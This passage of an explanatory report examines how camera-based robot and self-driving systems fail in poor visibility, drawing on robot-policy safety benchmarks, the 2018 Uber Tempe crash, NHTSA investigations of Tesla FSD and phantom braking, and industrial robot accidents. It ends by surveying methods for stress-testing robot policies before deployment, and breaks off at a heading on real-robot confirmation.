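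In one successful rollout, a robot lifted a pot but spent 62% of the time in a warning or violation zone. It crossed a spatial boundary midway through and stayed close to a heat source for about 40% of the rollout without touching the forbidden zone around it. Counting only violations would give a total of one and leave out the long exposure to heat.

Lyu and colleagues also tested five policies on ten of the tasks while degrading the images in steps. They changed the lighting first, then the appearance of the scene, then the viewpoint and how much of the scene was hidden, and finally added patterns designed to mislead the policy. The accumulated safety cost rose early and steeply, before the rate of safe success collapsed. A robot in worsening light could therefore keep finishing its task while passing closer and closer to the pan.

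The scoring explains part of this pattern. The cost starts to rise in the warning zone, while the rate of safe success falls only when the robot fails or commits a violation. The early rise is a useful warning sign, but it measures near misses rather than harm. Each step also kept the earlier changes, so the test can't show how large the effect of lighting was compared with that of viewpoint.

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the same effect. In a task that required avoiding obstacles on a table, π0.5 succeeded in 58% of rollouts and collided in 2.7%. Changing the camera's viewpoint raised the collision rate to 4.7%, although the success rate also rose slightly, to 60.7%. Image noise raised the collision rate only to 3.3%, and rearranging the objects raised it the most, to 6.3%. Such low rates involve few collisions, so the differences are only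 suggestive.

Cui and colleagues' test ends a rollout and counts it as a failure as soon as the robot breaks a safety rule. This rules out unsafe successes, but the failure rate then combines dangerous failures with harmless ones, so it needs to be reported with the collision rate. When π0.5 had to work around a simulated human hand in an unfamiliar pose, it succeeded in 51.3% of rollouts and collided in 10%. Failures often came from hesitating, wobbling back and forth or running out of time, whereas Lyu and colleagues found frequent unsafe failures. One likely reason for the difference is that Cui and colleagues had trained the policies on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations.

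### Unsafe success with a clear image

Robots also break safety limits when their cameras work normally, so tests of bad images need a baseline. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides one by adding safety measurements to existing simulated tasks without changing the tasks. It tests 24 policies on LIBERO, RoboCasa-365 (a set of kitchen tasks), or both.

A rollout counts as unsafe if the robot breaks any limit that applies to the task. The main limits are a contact force of 200 newtons, 5 millimetres of movement for an object that isn't part of the task, and 15 degrees of tilt for an object the robot is carrying. Fan and colleagues drop a limit when the task requires breaking it, as when a robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

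On LIBERO, 15 policies succeeded in more than 90% of rollouts, yet each was unsafe in 18% to 28% of them. On the kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe. Across 18,000 combined rollouts, excluding five of the nine policies tested on the kitchen tasks, 58% of failures and 22% of successes broke a limit.

Policies that succeeded more often were not reliably safer. In one group of policies tested on the kitchen tasks, the success rate ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe rollouts stayed between 48.9% and 52%. The policy with the most successes therefore also had the most unsafe successes, which made up 37.7% of its rollouts. Lyu and colleagues found instead that more capable policies were safer, but their full results cover only four policies. Fan and colleagues' larger comparison suggests that a high success rate is weak evidence of safety once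 the task is held fixed.

Some of these violations may result from the tasks or the limits rather than from flaws in the policies. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful rollout of every policy broke a limit. The robot may need firm contact to do the task, or the limit may be too strict for it. The totals also depend on the limit chosen. With a force limit of 200 newtons, an average of 46% of successes on the kitchen tasks are unsafe. That share rises to 71% with a limit of 100 newtons and falls to 26% with a limit of 500.

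Counting collisions alone would not solve the problem. *SafeStage* (2026) points out that handling objects requires deliberate contact, and that many hazards come from how objects end up relative to each other. Some of these hazards remain after the robot has finished. For example, a robot could follow its instruction but leave a cup half over the edge of the table, and the cup could then fall on someone's foot.

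Mobile robots can also complete a task unsafely. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) uses the term "dirty success" for a simulated run in which the robot reaches its destination after hitting something on the way. The number of dirty successes depends partly on whether the simulator stops a robot that hits a wall or lets it slide along the wall. If the robot slides, a simple check for blocked movement can miss the collision.

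Training can reduce how often a robot completes its task unsafely. Fan and colleagues took pairs of successful rollouts that began from the same position, one safe and one unsafe, and trained π0.5 to favour the safe one. Unsafe successes fell from 14.5% of rollouts to an average of 8.2% across three training runs, while the overall success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Nearly all of the unsafe examples involved nudging another object by more than 5 millimetres, so the result doesn't show that the method would prevent hard impacts. The images were also normal, and nobody has shown that the robot would still act more safely if its camera froze.

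### How far to trust a simulated force

The force figures are the least reliable of these measurements. Fan and colleagues warn that their physics simulator calculates contact only once per time step, which smooths out short, sharp impacts. They also warn that the size of a simulated force depends partly on the simulator. A real impact also depends on factors such as padding and how far a surface gives way.

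Most of the recorded force violations were very short. On LIBERO, the longest stretch above 200 newtons typically lasted one step, or 50 milliseconds. Counting only forces that lasted at least two steps eliminated 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% of those on the kitchen tasks. Even so, between 26% and 46% of successes on the kitchen tasks remained unsafe.

Suh and colleagues counted a high force only if it lasted for a quarter of a second, which excludes most brief spikes. But they recorded only the largest force at each step, not which surfaces were touching, so the 36% of rollouts with sustained high force under wrist freeze may include cases in which the robot pressed on the table, the target or its own arm. The rise in disturbance from 5.3% to 42.7% is firmer evidence because it depends on where objects ended up rather than on a calculated force.

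These forces don't show how often people would be injured. The scenes that Fan and colleagues used contain no people, and a force of 200 newtons affects a hand differently from a cupboard door. They took the 200-newton figure from guidance on robots that work beside people, as a rough stand-in. Cui and colleagues did simulate human hands, but they note that their simulation can't fully capture real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable human behaviour.

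Fan and colleagues also ran a small test on a real low-cost arm, using SmolVLA to put groceries in a box. The arm had no usable force sensor, so one researcher judged safety from video. The robot completed 26 of 40 trials, but in four of those 26 the item slipped or fell before the intended release and still landed in the box. In one of the four, the robot also moved an object it should have left alone.

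## When has a machine failed to see a person, and what followed?

A machine that recognises a person correctly can still hit them if it does so too late. The distance it needs in order to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the rate at which it then slows down. A car travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), with a delay of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², covers 7.5 metres before it begins to slow and almost 19 metres while slowing, or about 26 metres in all. If it detects a person 20 metres ahead, only 12.5 metres are left for braking. It reaches the person at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 12.5), which is about 8.7 m/s.

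Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 30 m/s the same car needs 90 metres. For a slow machine, the delay matters more than the braking distance. The gripper in the earlier example moves 5 centimetres during a delay of a tenth of a second, then only another 2.5 centimetres while braking at 5 m/s².

The delay runs from when light reaches the sensor to when the brakes act. It includes recognising the object, predicting its path, deciding what to do, and any deliberate wait. In the best-documented fatal case, the sensors registered the person in plenty of time, but the car lost that time in the later steps.

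### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, was driving itself along a mapped route at about 45 mph. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct how the software had classified the woman from moment to moment.

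| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | The software's label for her | Its prediction of her path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still and along the left lane, alternating |
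| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, but the main harm came from what happened each time its label for her changed. A wrong label alone need not have been fatal, since a car should avoid hitting vehicles and bicycles too.

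The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following the lane. When the label changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as new. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. It therefore predicted that a woman walking steadily across the road would either stand still in the next lane or travel along it, and neither prediction put her in front of the car. If the software had kept her earlier positions, they would have shown her moving sideways towards the car's lane, even when she was labelled "unknown".

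The NTSB attributes the missing label to a design that did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Such crossings weren't rare there. A few months later, the city counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours on a stretch of about 500 feet with no pavement, although a nearby music event probably raised the number.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from the point of collision. By the formula above, it needed about 39 metres to stop, assuming half a second's delay and braking at 7 m/s², the maximum Uber's software allowed. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when roughly 22 metres remained.

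The car then did not react for one second. Uber had built in this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause the software was meant to check the hazard while the employee took over, but it gave her no alert. The car covered almost 19 metres in that second.

The software was designed to brake hard after the pause only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The employee took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

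Police calculated that the Volvo could have slowed at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. If it had started braking at that rate a fifth of a second after the software predicted the collision, it would have hit the woman at about 14 mph. This estimate is rough because brakes take time to build up force, but she would have had a much better chance of surviving.

### Was it too dark to see her?

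Investigators who went to the site at the same hour could see considerably farther than the video from the car's forward camera suggested, and five of the six nearby street lamps were working when police arrived. In the video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, shoes first, so a viewer might reasonably conclude that the darkness had hidden her.

The car also had radar and lidar, which emit their own radio waves or light. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before. The camera images may well have been poor, but the car had her position for more than five seconds. In the terms used earlier, this was a perception error, and it began with how the car labeled her and predicted her path.

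The employee in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least reduce the force of the impact.

Uber also had Volvo's emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

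Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and its pedestrian braking was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, about how fast the car was going. The result is therefore a best case. Still, it suggests that a system already on sale in 2017 could have recognized a pedestrian whom the experimental system never identified as one.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. The company also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving, put a second employee in the car and began monitoring whether its operators were paying attention. Most of these changes would help even if the car got no better at recognising people.

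### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Investigators are asking whether the images used by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) were good enough, and whether the car could detect when they were not. FSD steers and brakes but requires the driver to keep watching the road. It relies only on cameras because Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021.

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA closed the preliminary stage, which covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, and moved the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the new stage covers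 an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and typically comes before a recall.

The alleged defect concerns Tesla's degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor, as in fog, and warn the driver. NHTSA (2026) opened the analysis to assess whether the system detects this in time for the driver to respond.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's software either failed to detect common conditions such as glare or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which the software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

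An alert one second before impact is almost useless to a driver who takes a second and a half to react and, at 30 m/s, travels 45 metres before braking. Drivers can't tell how much of the road the cameras can't detect, even when they can see the fog or low sun. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, raises the possibility that the drivers in the nine crashes didn't know the software was impaired, or didn't know that they had to intervene.

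The letter leaves out conditions the car can handle, such as rain that the wipers clear, darkness that the headlights light up, and bright light that a change of exposure corrects. This fits the experiments on robot arms, where automatic exposure seemed to make up for a dim room. The remaining conditions are harder to handle, because fog scatters light before it reaches the lens and strong glare can permanently erase detail from the image.

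### What Tesla changed, and what it has answered

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

Tesla says a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of vision from glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had introduced it or which cars had it.

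The July letter contains 24 questions. NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed the chime. In other questions, it asks what Tesla has led drivers to expect, citing Elon Musk's public statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

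Very little of Tesla's side is public. Its response to a follow-up email in July 2025 is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Most answers to the 2026 letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions. Those include questions about the details of each crash, the radar document and the design of the driver alerts. An engineering analysis is an investigation, so opening one doesn't establish that a defect exists.

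Other fatal crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance are even harder to interpret. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two in which the Tesla had been stationary in a live traffic lane with the system engaged. A car might stop there because it misread a shadow, a component failed or the driver did something, but Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem in three other cases. "Engaged" means only that the system was on, so none of these crashes can count as evidence about vision until more of the record is public.

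### A man carrying a box

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot crushed a man to death at a bell pepper packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The robot lifted boxes of peppers and stacked them on pallets. The man, who was in his forties, worked for a robotics company that had sent him to check the robot's sensor.

In one of the first reports, the Korea Times (2023), relaying a news agency report that cited police, wrote that the robot had apparently malfunctioned and identified the man as a box. Another early report, in the Asia Business Daily, gave the same explanation in its headline, *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*.

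A day later, police gave a different account. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), Kang Jin-gi, the head of investigations at the local police station, described the robot as a simple box-moving machine with no advanced artificial intelligence. A second officer, speaking anonymously, said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Security video showed the man holding a box near the robot, and the officer thought the box had probably triggered the arm.

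If that is right, the sensor correctly detected the box the man was holding and the arm went to pick it up, so a more accurate box detector would not have helped him. The officer described sensors designed to find boxes, and neither he nor Kang mentioned any designed to detect people.

According to the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, early evidence pointed towards human error, but police were still investigating whether the robot was defective or badly designed. The worker was there to check the sensor, so a sensor fault is also possible. Police did not explain why the arm could move while someone was within its reach. They also did not identify the sensor as a camera, so this is a poor example of robot vision failing.

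According to the same reports, a robot seriously injured a worker who was examining it at a car-parts factory in Gunsan earlier that year. In both cases a person had approached the machine to inspect it, and anyone doing that depends on the machine staying off, whatever its sensors can detect.

At another packaging business, in Queensland, Australia, a robotic arm restarted on 8 January 2025, knocked a worker over and pressed down on them, breaking three ribs. The company pleaded guilty to failing in its safety duty, and a court sentenced it in July 2026. In its summary, the Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor notes a lack of isolation (cutting off a machine's energy so that it can't restart) and doesn't attribute the accident to vision.

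### Braking for nothing

Uber's one-second pause was meant to avoid the opposite error, reacting to a hazard that isn't there. Tesla drivers complained of this error so often that it became known as phantom braking.

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking, covering 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. Typically, a car traveling at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. The driver usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts reports about roughly 25,900 vehicles after removing duplicates, which is nearly 4% of those covered. It counts no collisions.

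Many of the complaints described sunny weather with shadows on the road. Shadows are a plausible cause, since they also disrupted robot arms in laboratory tests. Some of Tesla's data also correlated with its move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. But complaints can't establish either explanation, and sunny, shadowed roads are common.

The danger comes mainly from the car behind. If its driver brakes in the same way after a delay, the gap between the cars shrinks by the drop in speed multiplied by the delay. A drop of 20 mph (9 m/s) and a delay of 1.5 seconds shorten the gap by about 13 metres. A driver following two seconds behind at 30 m/s has a gap of 60 metres, but one only 10 metres behind would hit the car in front.

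NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action, citing the low demonstrated hazard. Tesla had released two relevant software updates in early 2022, and reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA noted in the closing document that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

### Why the two errors are linked

Engineers can't just tell a car to brake at the slightest suspicion. In a simplified example, if hitting a person is a thousand times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake only when the chance that a person is there exceeds about 0.1%. That still seems to favour a very cautious setting.

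But the software makes this judgement many times a second. At 30 images a second, with a false alarm in one image per million, the car would brake for nothing about once every nine hours of driving. Requiring the hazard to appear in ten images in a row would remove most of those false alarms, but it would delay braking by a third of a second. In the example at the start of this section, that delay raises the speed at which the car hits the person from 8.7 to 11.6 m/s.

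Better sensors or software can reduce both false detections and missed hazards. Moving the threshold or adding a pause only reduces one by increasing the other, so less phantom braking is an improvement only if the car still detects as many real hazards. NHTSA has asked Tesla for every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, along with any effect on the rate of missed hazards. Tesla's answer was among those postponed to September.

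### How common are these failures?

The number of reports can be a misleading measure of danger, as the two Tesla investigations show. Phantom braking led to reports about 25,900 vehicles but no known collisions, while the poor-visibility investigation involves nine crashes and a death. Drivers notice needless braking and can report it, but a car that fails to detect an obstacle gives no sign of it unless something goes wrong.

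Publicity also affects the numbers. NHTSA found that phantom-braking complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of its investigation and media coverage. But Tesla told the regulator that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting, so the count of nine is best read as a minimum.

Dividing the nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles would not give a meaningful crash rate, because owners use the system for very different amounts of driving, and some may hardly use it at all. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help. The most useful figure would be the distance driven in glare, fog and dust, compared with the record of human drivers in the same conditions. Without that comparison, the nine crashes show that the system can fail in poor visibility, but not whether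 it does worse than a person would.

A long record without a serious accident can also give false confidence. By the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Even if all those drives had been equally demanding and free of deaths, the record would have been statistically consistent with a fatal failure rate as high as about one in 17,000 drives. Most of the drives probably never tested the car's weakness, because that required a pedestrian to be crossing away from a crosswalk as the car arrived.

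Uber's earlier incidents gave little sign of the problem either. Besides the fatal crash, the NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the test car, and 25 of those were rear-end crashes. Some may have followed needless braking by the test car, but the count alone doesn't show that. The test car struck something in only two cases, first a bent post and then a parked car. In the second case, the operator was steering.

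Workplace records are even harder to use. The Asia Business Daily reports that about 95% of robot injuries occur in manufacturing, but most industrial robots have worked in factories, so the figure is a poor measure of how dangerous each robot is, and it includes no information about what the robots could see.

In the Queensland accident, "the arm reactivated" accurately describes what happened to the worker but doesn't identify the cause. It would fit a colleague pressing the start button, an electrical fault, or a sensor wrongly indicating that the area was clear, and only the last involves perception. The share of unexpected start-ups in a set of injury reports therefore doesn't measure how often vision failed, especially since many industrial robots work without cameras.

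To attribute an accident to vision, an investigator needs the sensor data, the software's estimate of the scene and the commands that followed, all with synchronized timestamps. The NTSB had these for the Tempe crash, so it could tell whether the problem was a late prediction or a dark image. If Uber had released only the video, the crash would probably have been blamed on a camera that couldn't see in the dark.

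## How can these weaknesses be found before a robot is deployed?

Uber's long record on the Tempe route did not reveal the weakness behind the fatal crash. A developer who waits for rare conditions to turn up may wait until someone gets hurt, so testers have to create them on purpose. A reasonable test programme has five steps:

1. List the conditions the robot will meet in use.
2. Change one condition at a time to see which ones matter.
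3. Change several together.
4. Search automatically for the worst cases.
5. Repeat the important cases on the real robot.

Testers can carry out much of the middle three steps with simulators, edited photographs and generated video, but each omits something that matters for safety.

### Listing the conditions

For the robot that puts cups on trays, the list might include low sun through the window, a single lamp at night, a glass cup, a steel kettle, a scene camera knocked slightly out of place, and a hand reaching across the table. Each entry needs a range, such as 40 to 2,000 lux at the table, because a term like "dim light" is too vague to test.

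The list should also separate conditions that exist from the start from those that arise partway through, because testing only one kind can hide a weakness. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which extends the LIBERO tabletop tasks, has 22 changes of the first kind and 20 of the second. It reports results for 17 policies, including LingBot-VA, a world-action model (a policy that also predicts how the scene will change). LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of rollouts when the place where the object belonged was in a new position from the start, but in only 29.2% when that place moved during the rollout. The pattern reversed for camera changes, with 6.3% success when the change was there from the start and 60.8% when it came later.

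Testers should also include any planned response the robot has to a disturbance. In the same benchmark, pausing after a disturbance raised average success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four policies but lowered it by 16 points for OpenVLA-OFT.

### Changing one thing at a time

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is an early simulated test of this kind. It has 20 tasks and 14 kinds of change, including lighting colour, camera position, distractors and object friction. Individual changes typically cut the success rates of the tested policies by 30% to 50%. Fei and colleagues later applied the same approach to VLAs in *LIBERO-Plus*.

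Such tests can reveal differences between models that ordinary scores don't show. On one group of tasks in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of trials after testers moved the objects, while OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0%.

A more recent benchmark, *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), covers 96 settings and about 196,000 simulated rollouts of six models. π0.5 succeeded in 97% of rollouts with no changes, 93% when a distractor had the target's colour, and 92% when one had its shape. Success fell to 22% when the distractor stood where the target normally stands. The benchmark also recorded which object the gripper touched, and in that last condition the gripper touched only the distractor in far more rollouts. A success rate alone could not have shown whether the robot chose the wrong object or grasped the right one clumsily.

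A high success rate can be a warning sign when a robot can't see its target clearly. When the researchers hid some or all of the target object in the camera images, π0.5 still succeeded in 93% of rollouts, probably by relying on the object's usual position. A robot that reaches for a cup it can't see may also reach for the cup's usual place after someone has put a hand there.

Testers also need to try each change at several strengths. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 66% of rollouts with mild camera shake, 64% with moderate shake and 31.5% with severe shake, so a test that stopped at the moderate level would have missed the large drop. The harshest setting is not always the hardest for the policy, since GR00T's success rate with distractors rose from 72% at the mildest level to 81.5% at the harshest.

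### Changing several things together

A policy's results on separate tests are a poor guide to how it will do when the tested conditions are combined. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 70% of rollouts under one change and 92.5% under another. If the two changes caused failures independently, it should have succeeded in about 65% (0.70 × 0.925) with both present, but it succeeded in only 12.5%. Across three such combinations, five policies all scored between 9.2% and 12.9%, although none had scored below 69.6% on any of the individual changes.

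These scores are suspiciously similar. The benchmark uses eight tasks, and one in eight is 12.5%, so the policies may have done well at one task and failed the other seven almost every time. A real weakness could produce that pattern, but so could a combination that makes seven of the tasks impossible. Before attributing the failures to the policies, a tester should check that another system, or a person controlling the robot, can do those seven tasks under the same conditions.

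Pumacay and colleagues found that applying all their changes at once cut the success rate of PerAct, a policy that works from a three-dimensional grid of the scene, by 28 percentage points. Training PerAct on scenes that included all the changes recovered about 21 of those points. This suggests that the tasks were still largely possible and that most of the loss came from unfamiliar conditions.

Nobody can test every combination of conditions. Even ten conditions, each either present or absent, give 1,024 combinations, but only 45 pairs. Testers can start with the pairs, then add larger groups that occur together in practice, such as the glare, long shadows and colour change that come with late afternoon sun.

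### Searching for the worst case

A person writing test scenes by hand will mostly think of failures they already expect. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) generates scenes automatically instead. Its program picks suitable target objects, places them at random, adds distractors, and can then change the brightness or move the camera. It rejects impossible requests, such as putting an apple inside a drink can. Producing 18,604 scenes and running seven models took about 580 hours of computing on graphics processors.

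Researchers took the 1,434 cases that a model had passed under default conditions and reran each three times with the lighting made up to 20 times brighter or dimmer. The models passed 61.3% of these reruns, and 34.0% when the camera was moved instead. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and did poorly even in default conditions, so the method is now more interesting than the scores. Because only passed cases were rerun, the test could detect failures caused by a change but not improvements.

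Testers should inspect the images as well as the success rates. In the task of moving one object near another, for example, OpenVLA passed all 127 of its scenes in every rerun with changed lighting, but in the task of picking up an object it passed only about a third. The first task may have been insensitive to light, or the lighting change may have barely affected the images in those scenes. Testers can't tell which from the success rates alone.

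Random generation can easily miss a small group of dangerous scenes. If one scene in a thousand is dangerous, 1,000 random scenes have a 37% chance of containing none. A guided search does better by starting from the scene with the smallest safety margin, changing it slightly and keeping whichever version comes closer to a violation. The near-miss scores that Lyu and colleagues recorded in ForesightSafety-VLA would suit this search. However, a guided search deliberately collects bad cases, so the share of its scenes that end in failure does not estimate how often the robot will fail in use.

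### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Building a simulator that looks like a particular kitchen can take months. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, avoided this by editing photographs from the robot's own cameras. (Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail.) Their method works as follows:

1. Take images from the start of ordinary rollouts, and have an image-editing model change one thing, such as the colour of the light or the height of the table.
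2. Have a vision-language model choose the best of four edited versions, or reject them all.
3. Feed the edited images to the policy and measure how far its internal features are from those that ordinary images produce.
4. Flag every image whose distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the share of ordinary images flagged matches the policy's ordinary failure rate.
5. Predict that the policy will fail in the share of rollouts equal to the share of edited images flagged.

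If a policy succeeds in 65% of ordinary rollouts, the threshold is set to flag 35% of ordinary images. If that threshold then flags 90% of images taken with the table at a different height, the predicted success rate at that height is 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials, covering two policies and 12 conditions. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The correlations between the predicted and actual rankings of the conditions were 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would reduce one policy's success far more than having a person stand nearby. That policy's success rate fell from about 65% to 10% when the table's height changed by a few centimetres, but hardly changed when a person stood nearby.

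With about 20 trials per condition, the measured success rates are uncertain. Chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 9 points, so the first policy's predictions were about as accurate as the experiment could show. The second policy's 19-point error is too large for chance alone to explain.

Better image editing might not fix this. When the team fed real images of the changed scenes to the same detector, the average errors were 20 and 21 points, though these figures came from far fewer images. The method also evaluates only the first moment of a rollout. It can't detect changes that don't show in an image, such as a heavier cup, and it edits each camera's view separately, so the views may be inconsistent. A more serious flaw for poor light is that editing the lighting leaves the shadows where they were, and shadows hurt performance more than dimness did in Jin and colleagues'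 tests.

The predictions were still useful for deciding what to fix. The team collected about 100 extra demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the robot was predicted to do worst, and retraining raised success in those conditions two- to sevenfold.

### Running the policy inside a generated video

An edited photograph can't show what happens after the robot starts moving. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team used a video-generating model, Veo 2, to simulate this. They trained it further on robot recordings so that it generates what four cameras would see next, given the current camera images and a series of planned arm positions. The policy uses the generated images to plan its next movement, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and scores the result.

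The team compared these scores with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The generated videos ranked the versions well but underestimated their success rates. For the best version, the team also compared the effects of distractors, a new background and an unfamiliar target object. Across these conditions, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. The ranking error was 0.06, which means roughly that when the simulator put two conditions in the wrong order, their real success rates differed by only a few percentage points. But the correlation is based on only a handful of conditions, none of which involved a change in lighting.

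The method is especially useful for hazards that would be unsafe to stage with real people. The team edited dangerous elements into ordinary scenes and watched what the policy did. When told to grab a red block quickly, it moved the gripper into a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team then reproduced both failures on a real robot with props.

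The paper presents these as examples and doesn't report how many predicted hazards failed to appear in reality or how many real hazards the videos missed. The number of missed hazards matters more for safety. Generated video is also least reliable when it shows contact, especially with small objects. In one case, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. A video that shows no problems therefore can't establish that a grip is gentle enough.

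### Composing new lighting from old recordings

Light adds up. If one raw image shows a table lit by lamp A and another shows the same table lit by lamp B, then adding the two, pixel by pixel, gives the image with both lamps on:

I(A and B) = I(A) + I(B)

A tester can also mix two images taken under different lighting, I(A) and I(B), in any proportion using λI(A) + (1 − λ)I(B), with λ between 0 and 1. For example, mixing about 56% of an image recorded at 140 lux with 44% of one recorded at 1,400 lux imitates 700 lux.

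*RoboLight* applies this to whole robot recordings. The researchers built a curtained enclosure with eight lamps and had the arm repeat the same movement under each kind of light, so the images matched frame by frame. They then mixed the matching images in steps of 1%, which turned 2,800 real recordings into 196,000.

The sums work only on raw sensor values, not on finished pictures. With a typical conversion, a point at a quarter of the sensor's range gets a pixel value of about 136 out of 255. Adding two such points should give half the range, which converts to about 186. Adding their finished pixel values instead gives 272, which is above the 255 maximum, so a moderately lit cup would come out pure white. The method also fails wherever glare has pushed the sensor to its maximum.

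To check the quality of the mixed images, the researchers trained one set of policies on them and another on real recordings made under the same light, then tested both on the real robot. Success rates on the three tasks were 65%, 80% and 25% with mixed images, and 70%, 95% and 35% with real ones. Overall, the policies succeeded in 34 of 60 rollouts with mixed images and 40 of 60 with real ones. The true drop in success rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 27 percentage points, so the mixed images are clearly useful, but these tests don't establish that they work as well as real ones.

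Scaling down the pixel values of a bright recording to imitate a dark room leaves too little noise in the image, so the tester has to add more. If a pixel collected 1,000 electrons, dividing its value by 50 also divides its noise by 50, to less than one electron. A real pixel that collects 20 electrons has noise of 6 or 7 electrons with the sensor described earlier. A recording can also show that new lighting changes the policy's next command, but not where the arm would end up after following it, because the recorded scene doesn't change in response to the command.

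The enclosure is also a good test rig. Under the lighting used in training, Diffusion Policy stacked three cubes in 14 of 20 rollouts. It stacked them in only 4 when the researchers halved the brightness, and in 2 when they dimmed only the lamps on the right. They also measured the distance between the first cube's actual position and where the policy expected it to be when the gripper closed. The average error rose from 12 millimetres to about 25 in both dimmer conditions. Measuring error in millimetres can reveal a growing problem before it causes failures, and it takes fewer rollouts than counting successes.

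### Confirming the results on the real robot

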